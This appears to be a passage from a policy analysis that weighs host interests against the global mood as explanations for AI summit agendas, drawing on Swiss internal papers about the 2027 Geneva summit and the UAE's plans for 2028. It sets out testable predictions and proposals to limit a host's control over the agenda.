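Evidence about a host's motives usually comes from speeches, but the Swiss government has also released internal papers under its transparency law. The papers, collected as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), come from Rösti's ministry (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA). In the main paper, from June 2025, the two ministries asked the cabinet to approve a summit and listed five things it would do for Switzerland. It would present the country as a strong place for AI innovation, let it act as a bridge-builder between rival powers, strengthen Geneva as a seat of international organisations, connect AI to international law and human rights, and encourage Swiss firms, especially small ones, to use more AI. The ministries cited France's summit as a model for the last of these.

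They were most specific about Geneva. They warned that officials at UN headquarters wanted to move digital policy to New York, that American policy was shrinking international organisations, and that other countries, "especially from the Gulf region", were trying to attract such organisations to their own cities. An AI summit would help Geneva defend its position.

These interests meet the first condition for supporting the host-interest explanation, because the ministries wrote them down almost 14 months before the cabinet chose the themes. Some also meet the second condition, since any host might want to look innovative, but very few have a diplomatic city to protect, and Switzerland is the official keeper of the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war. The papers are biased, though, because ministers asking colleagues for approval and money had good reason to stress what Switzerland would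 gain.

The public record is consistent with them. The Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) mentioned the country's standing as a research and innovation hub and the importance of international law and fundamental rights. The August 2026 announcement kept the first theme but did not mention international law. In *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, the business association digitalswitzerland presents a national AI action plan as the central Swiss contribution and hopes to make the country "a trustworthy hub for AI investments".

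Switzerland also has a treaty to promote. Ambassador Thomas Schneider led the negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in which 55 countries took part. In his New Delhi speech, *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) recommended the convention to "all countries on our planet" that share those values. He also argued against looking for a single institution or legal instrument, saying that governments had regulated engines through thousands of separate rules for cars, aircraft and factory machines. This argument suits a country that wants light regulation and hosts many specialised organisations, but not a campaign for one treaty on the most dangerous systems.

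In December 2025 the ministries budgeted a modest CHF 5.4 million, including a 10 per cent reserve, and estimated that Britain had spent about CHF 43 million on Bletchley. They set aside CHF 575,000 for communication and visibility but only CHF 85,000 for the meetings of about five working groups, although the budget excludes the salaries of the officials who will do most of the work on substance. The sponsorship offer is harder to reconcile with the promise that money will not affect the agenda. Companies paying at least CHF 250,000 would get a speaker on a panel in the official programme, though they would not get to choose the themes.

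Switzerland will hold federal elections in October 2027, four months after the summit, but the electoral motive looks weak. Several parties share the government, parliament elects the ministers, and the presidency passes to a different minister each year. A leader looking for votes would also be unlikely to propose inviting ministers instead of heads of government, as the Swiss ministries did. They made the proposal partly to save several million francs in security, and added that famous guests would bring less extra attention in Switzerland than in a large country with "a powerful president figure".

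### Opinion in late 2026

When India held its summit in February 2026, few leaders were talking publicly about frontier risks. The subject came back at the G7 in June. Then, in September, a group of 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems (Reich, 2026, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Critics dismissed their three-point plan as a sham solution.

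In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account said AI should remain under human control. By early December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

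This is a real but incomplete change since New Delhi. Trump gave no details, and none of the American proposals is law. Enthusiasm for growth also persists. In June the UAE joined 35 countries in signing a statement on AI opportunities at a Washington meeting of the American-led Pax Silica alliance, according to 24.ae's *الإمارات تعزز حضورها في تحالفات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Many governments now seem both worried about advanced AI and eager to profit from it.

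The change has reached the Swiss parliament. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported in October that members of the lower house from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. The same month, 30 members from both houses formed a parliamentary group on AI (Inside IT, *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026).

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues filed a parliamentary motion asking the cabinet to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe risks from the most capable AI. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), the cabinet partly shared the concern but opposed the motion. It supported a different motion, from all the parliamentary groups, that asked for more ambition and the money to match. Andrey, a Green politician who backed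 that second motion, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the government had "got an appetite" after hesitating at first.

So far, the Swiss government has welcomed a bigger summit and resisted a frontier safety treaty, as its earlier interests would suggest. But this evidence is early, and parliament can still pass a motion that the cabinet opposes.

### Predictions for Geneva

Evidence helps decide between the explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. In an invented example, the chance that the Geneva declaration will mention loss of control is 60 per cent under the global-mood explanation and 20 per cent under the host-interest explanation. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of the global-mood explanation at 60 ÷ (60 + 20), or 75 per cent, if the declaration mentions loss of control, and at 40 ÷ (40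 + 80), or 33 per cent, if it doesn't. But if the declaration has a 95 per cent chance of containing the word "trust" under both explanations, finding the word doesn't change the odds.

The global-mood column below assumes that the worry of late 2026 lasts until June.

| Observable sign | Host-interest explanation | Global-mood explanation | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety in the declaration | A general passage on safe use, with nothing on loss of control | A separate section on severe risks from frontier AI | High |
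| Company commitments | Transparency, human rights and use by small firms | Testing, risk thresholds and conditions for stopping, at least as strict as in Seoul | High |
| Investment | The government announces and counts investment in Switzerland | Companies may announce deals, but the government gives them little attention | Moderate |
| Legal proposals | Support for existing international law and the Council of Europe convention | Talks on binding rules for the most capable systems | High |
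| New institutions | An office or follow-up process based in Geneva, whatever its subject | A body for frontier risks, wherever it is based | Moderate |
| References to trust, human rights and responsible AI | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| Wider access for developing countries | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| A session on the *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| American and Chinese signatures | Depends on their governments | Depends on their governments | Uninformative |

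The scientific report and the demand for wider access have both outlasted earlier changes of host and mood, so neither can distinguish between the explanations. The legal row is probably the best test, because the Swiss government has already said which of the two outcomes it prefers.

Comparing the Geneva programme with the declaration will also help show who wanted a topic included. If the declaration has a section on frontier risks but the programme has no ministerial session on them, the guests probably asked for that section. If there is a session but the declaration barely mentions these risks, Switzerland may have wanted to say more about them than its guests would accept.

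A serious complication is that a frontier safety summit could also serve the Swiss brand motive. Andrey wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel is for banking, the city where the world negotiates rules for the largest risks, and argues that trust is a condition of innovation. That role would strengthen International Geneva as surely as a trade fair would. If Switzerland held such a summit, a defender of the host-interest explanation could count it as evidence for that explanation.

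The claim would be weak, because the government's own documents are evidence against it. Frontier safety is not among the five aims of 2025, Schneider argued against relying on one instrument, Rösti wants minimal governance, and the cabinet has opposed the treaty motion. If the government had taken Andrey's view in 2025, the predictions in the table would be different. If it adopts that view by June, the more likely reason is the pressure that began to build in the autumn of 2026, and the result should count as evidence for the global-mood explanation even though Swiss politicians will have made the decision.

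Britain is due to chair the G20 in 2027, so its texts on AI can be compared with those from the Geneva summit. If frontier risks dominate Britain's texts and are nearly absent from Geneva's, a single worldwide mood can't easily explain both.

### Predictions for the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has published much less about its plans for 2028, so the evidence comes from what it is already doing. Its industry motive is probably the strongest of any host so far. It is spending heavily on data centres at home and abroad, including the campus it promised France in 2025. In October 2026 Abu Dhabi held its own AI summit, which focused on using AI in health care, energy and public services (Rasheed, 2026, *AI race enters a new phase*).

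The UAE also has a clear brand motive. The World Bank (2026) announced in October that Abu Dhabi would host its annual meetings with the International Monetary Fund in 2029. Emirati officials are doing roughly what the Swiss ministries feared from the Gulf, which makes the next two AI summit hosts competitors for the same role. The UAE's third interest is its alliance with the United States. *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (Gulf News, 2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency, describes the UAE as a trusted and innovation-driven partner.

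The electoral motive offers no prediction for the UAE, which has no competitive national elections. But if the 2028 summit is as large and as carefully staged as New Delhi's, elections can't be necessary for that kind of publicity.

Nobody can know what governments will think about AI in 2028, so the global-mood explanation predicts only that the UAE summit will resemble other international meetings that year, such as the G20 under South Korea. The table shows what would follow if governments were still worried about AI.

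| Observable sign | Host-interest explanation | Global-mood explanation, if worry lasts | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the programme | Use of AI in industry and government | Severe risks and testing | High |
| Company commitments | Deals, access to computing power and training | Stricter thresholds, with Emirati companies among the signatories | High |
| Investment | Emirati funds and companies announce large deals | Emirati funds and companies announce large deals | Uninformative |
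| Legal proposals | Few binding rules, and wording that Washington accepts | Binding rules on frontier AI | Moderate |
| Promises of "safe" and "inclusive" AI | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |

Investment is weaker evidence in the UAE than in Switzerland, because Emirati funds routinely announce large AI deals, with or without a summit. The company commitments should be stronger evidence, because a host that followed its industrial interests would be unlikely to ask the two Emirati signatories of the Seoul commitments for anything stricter. Legal proposals are only moderately useful evidence, since American opposition could keep binding rules out of the text whatever the host wanted.

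The two summits will be most useful as evidence when compared. They are likely to take place about a year apart, under hosts that differ in almost everything except their wish to attract investment and international organisations. If worry about AI stays high throughout, and Geneva gives frontier safety a large place on the agenda but the UAE drops it, that would be stronger evidence of a host's influence than either summit could provide alone. If both gave it a large place, contrary to the interests each host had stated or acted on, the global-mood explanation would look much more plausible.

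### Proposals to limit the host's control

Velasco and colleagues proposed four remedies in 2025. Countries would bid to host in an open process, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a troika. A steering committee of several governments would oversee continuity between summits. Advanced AI would have its own track, so that a host could add subjects without pushing out frontier safety.

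Governments have adopted parts of this, mostly by habit. The Swiss papers describe "a kind of troika" that has developed informally among successive hosts. Switzerland co-chaired one of India's working groups and had been in contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024. But the ministries do not mention any right for the other two members to object to a host's themes.

Countries also compete to host, but the competition has no rules. UVEK and EDA wrote in December 2025 that other countries wanted the 2027 summit and that the decision lay with India. They budgeted CHF 130,000 to win it, including CHF 50,000 for an exhibition stand in New Delhi, and lobbied India through several channels. A formal bidding process could require candidates to publish their themes before a host is chosen. Switzerland won in February 2026 and settled its themes in August, so India can't have judged the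 bid on a finished agenda. The present arrangement may add to a host's power, because the host can favour a successor that likes its approach. Schneider told the Delhi audience that Switzerland very much supported India's three principles.

France had a steering committee only for its own summit. For Geneva, the Swiss government plans working groups and has collected more than 80 suggestions from federal offices and outside groups, while the cabinet retains control of strategy. The government has not announced a separate track for advanced AI.

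Whether the first three remedies would change anything depends on why the agendas shifted. Suppose four successive hosts prefer agendas at 4, 2, 8 and 6 on the earlier scale from risk (0) to growth (10). If each host decides alone, the agenda jumps by 6 points between the second summit and the third. If a troika gives equal weight to the previous, current and next hosts, the second summit scores (4 + 2 + 8) ÷ 3, or about 4.7, and the third scores (2 + 8 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 5.3, so the jump shrinks to less than 1 point.

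Now suppose that all four governments agree, and that their shared preference moves from 3 to 7 between the second and third summits. The agenda moves by 4 points with or without a troika, because averaging identical preferences changes nothing. A steering committee would not reduce the shift either if its members had all changed their minds. Open bidding would offer a choice between candidates who wanted much the same summit.

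A separate track for advanced AI is a partial exception. With its own staff and budget, it could continue for some years after governments became less worried, as the scientific report has done. But governments would still have to pay for it and send people with the authority to make agreements. If governments have become worried again, and if that worry is what drives summit agendas, Geneva should give frontier safety a larger place on its agenda even without any of these reforms.
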